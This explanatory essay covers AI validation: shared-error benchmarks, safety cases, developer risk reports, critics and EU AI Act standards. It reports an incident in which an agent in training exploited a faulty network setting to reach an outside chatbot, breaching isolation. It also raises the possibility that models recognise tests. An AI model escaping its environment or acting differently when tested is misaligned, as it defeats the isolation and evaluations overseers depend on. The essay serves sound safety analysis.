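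A calculation in dollars also leaves out people whose losses the firm doesn't pay for. Mondal and Bhardwaj's example of a coding assistant lists separate goals for senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and end users. Layout faults may be the ones that junior engineers pick up, and a single total would hide that loss.

### Evidence that shares its errors

Two pieces of evidence provide weaker support together if they tend to be wrong in the same cases. Suppose 1,000 models take two benchmarks, and 500 of them have the capability both benchmarks are meant to measure. On each benchmark, 90% of the capable models and 20% of the others pass.

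| Evidence | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Two benchmarks with independent errors | 405 | 20 | 95% |
| Two benchmarks whose shared grader is fooled by the same models | 405 | 100 | 80% |

In the last row, the same automated grader scores both benchmarks and gives high marks to fluent nonsense, so the 100 incapable models that passed one benchmark also pass the other. The second benchmark excludes none of them but fails 45 capable models, so passing both is slightly weaker evidence of capability than passing one. If people graded the second benchmark and made different mistakes, the probability that a model passing both is capable would return to 95%.

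Bayes' theorem covers both cases if the second result is judged in light of the first:

odds after both passes = odds before × [P(A | capable) ÷ P(A | not capable)] × [P(B | A, capable) ÷ P(B | A, not capable)]

Here A and B are passes on the two benchmarks. With the shared grader, the last fraction is 0.9 ÷ 1. Multiplying the two benchmarks' separate ratios would instead use 0.9 ÷ 0.2, which is five times the correct value.

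Two trials that recruit the same kind of volunteer can share errors. Before counting a second result as new evidence, it helps to ask what could have made the first wrong and whether that would also have affected the second.

### Safety cases

The firm can set a break-even rate because its mistakes are frequent and can be priced. For a reactor or an aircraft, engineers instead write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired.

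A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions. Some safety cases also list *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Part of the software firm's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The agent can change page layout without review.
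- **Reasoning:** Mistakes are rare enough, and cheap enough to reverse, that review would cost more than it saves.
- **Evidence:** Engineers found one wrong fix in 40, and the firm reversed a planted fault in 12 minutes.
- **Assumption:** Layout changes cannot affect payments.
- **Defeater:** All 40 fixes came from the English-language site.

The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim is easy to omit. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A model's failure on hacking tasks supports that claim only if the tasks were hard enough and the testers got the best performance they could from the model, and the safety case needs to argue for both.

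Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the safety case to AI and proposed four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

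### How AI developers use them in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the process. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards, and it may stop training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust *alignment* (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.

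OpenAI wants this evidence to eventually take the form of safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It also acknowledged that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

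An incident that month showed the value of safeguards that fail separately. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot, so the claim that the training environment was isolated was false. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. If one wrong setting could disable both layers, the second would add little protection, just as the second benchmark adds little evidence when it uses the same grader.

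Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered main claims about *misalignment* (aims or behaviour that developers did not intend) and a list of limitations. One main claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic does not yet know about. The four claims supporting it are each worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their behaviour.

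Four moderately strong arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the assessment of the current models, and probably also the evidence from earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests. The four arguments together are therefore likely to provide weaker support than four independent ones would.

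An argument can also depend on a safeguard that isn't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic discovered an 11-month gap in its filters and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Anthropic could have found the gap by checking whether the filters were on, but not by testing them more thoroughly.

Outside reviewers can look for such problems if they have enough access. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted report and other materials, and found the evidence generally clear, though in places it needed more analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they reviewed its misalignment section in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it made no redactions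 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can judge its reasoning but can't discover that a filter was off. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has since begun hosting assessors from four organisations on site to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### What critics say

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI developers have adopted the term without enough of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, whereas AI safety cases have mostly argued that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. If developers write the safety case after deciding to release the model, it may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision without affecting it.

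Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows how, even in theory, to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to let development continue, so companies could proceed dangerously with the auditors' approval. A case for release also does not cover other risks, such as the theft of a model that the company never releases. Westover would prefer to slow development now, for example by barring companies from using their newest models for AI research for six months.

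Clymer and colleagues' categories help explain Westover's concern. The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The remaining arguments depend on controls and on a model's trustworthiness, which are much harder to establish. Westover also warns that safety cases could delay development for too long, so his objection is more about unreliable verdicts than lenient ones.

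Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Her proposal is compatible with a good safety case, which also needs such evidence. Unlike her proposal, though, a safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough, and people looking for support for a claim may overlook evidence they did not expect.

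### When the law presumes conformity

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Some are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to turn such phrases into conditions a company can check.

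Under Article 40, a system that meets these standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity with the requirements", but only to the extent that the standards cover those requirements. The presumption begins once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An international standard such as ISO 42001, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names as an influence, doesn't create this presumption by itself.

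The standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025. Public consultation on the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, began only in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

The case for the presumption is that it makes compliance cheaper and more predictable. Experts can study what level of accuracy is appropriate once for everyone, so that each small company doesn't have to decide for itself and then persuade a regulator. Under Article 43, makers of some biometric systems can also assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must do it.

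The objection is that the presumption moves the validity question from the company to the body that writes the standard. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft Act would leave important decisions about people's rights to private standards bodies with little experience in that area. Also, if a standard contains a false assumption, every company that follows it has the same fault, so their certificates of conformity are no more independent than two benchmarks that share a grader.

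The Act partly allows for this. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities must require its operator to address the risk. A legal presumption assigns the burden of proof, and can do so fairly even when the standard is imperfect. As evidence that a system works, however, conformity is only as good as the studies behind the standard, so standards bodies should publish those studies and regulators should collect outcome data.

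### When to validate again

A validity argument applies to a particular system, use and population, so a change in any of them can undermine it. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk, and that OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months.

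The written steps show which evidence to gather again after a change. If the software firm replaces the agent's model, it needs to examine a new sample of fixes and run the agent on a copy of the site again, because the new model may make different mistakes even if it scores higher. The firm's evidence about how quickly it can reverse a bad fix still holds. If the firm opens a Japanese site, the agent and the test suite stay the same, but the sample of 40 English-language fixes may not represent the new site's faults.

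A measure turning into a goal is harder to notice because nothing in the system has to change. If the firm starts paying the agent's supplier by pass rate, the supplier has a reason to train the agent on the firm's tests. By Goodhart's law, passes may then become more common but weaker evidence. The firm should repeat its check with deliberately wrong fixes, this time using ones that imitate the agent's own mistakes, and keep some tests hidden from the supplier.

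Regular sampling can catch changes that nobody reports. Suppose engineers examine 20 unattended fixes a month and investigate if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 4%, they will have a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate rises to 15%, they have a 60% chance of noticing in the first month and an 84% chance within two months.
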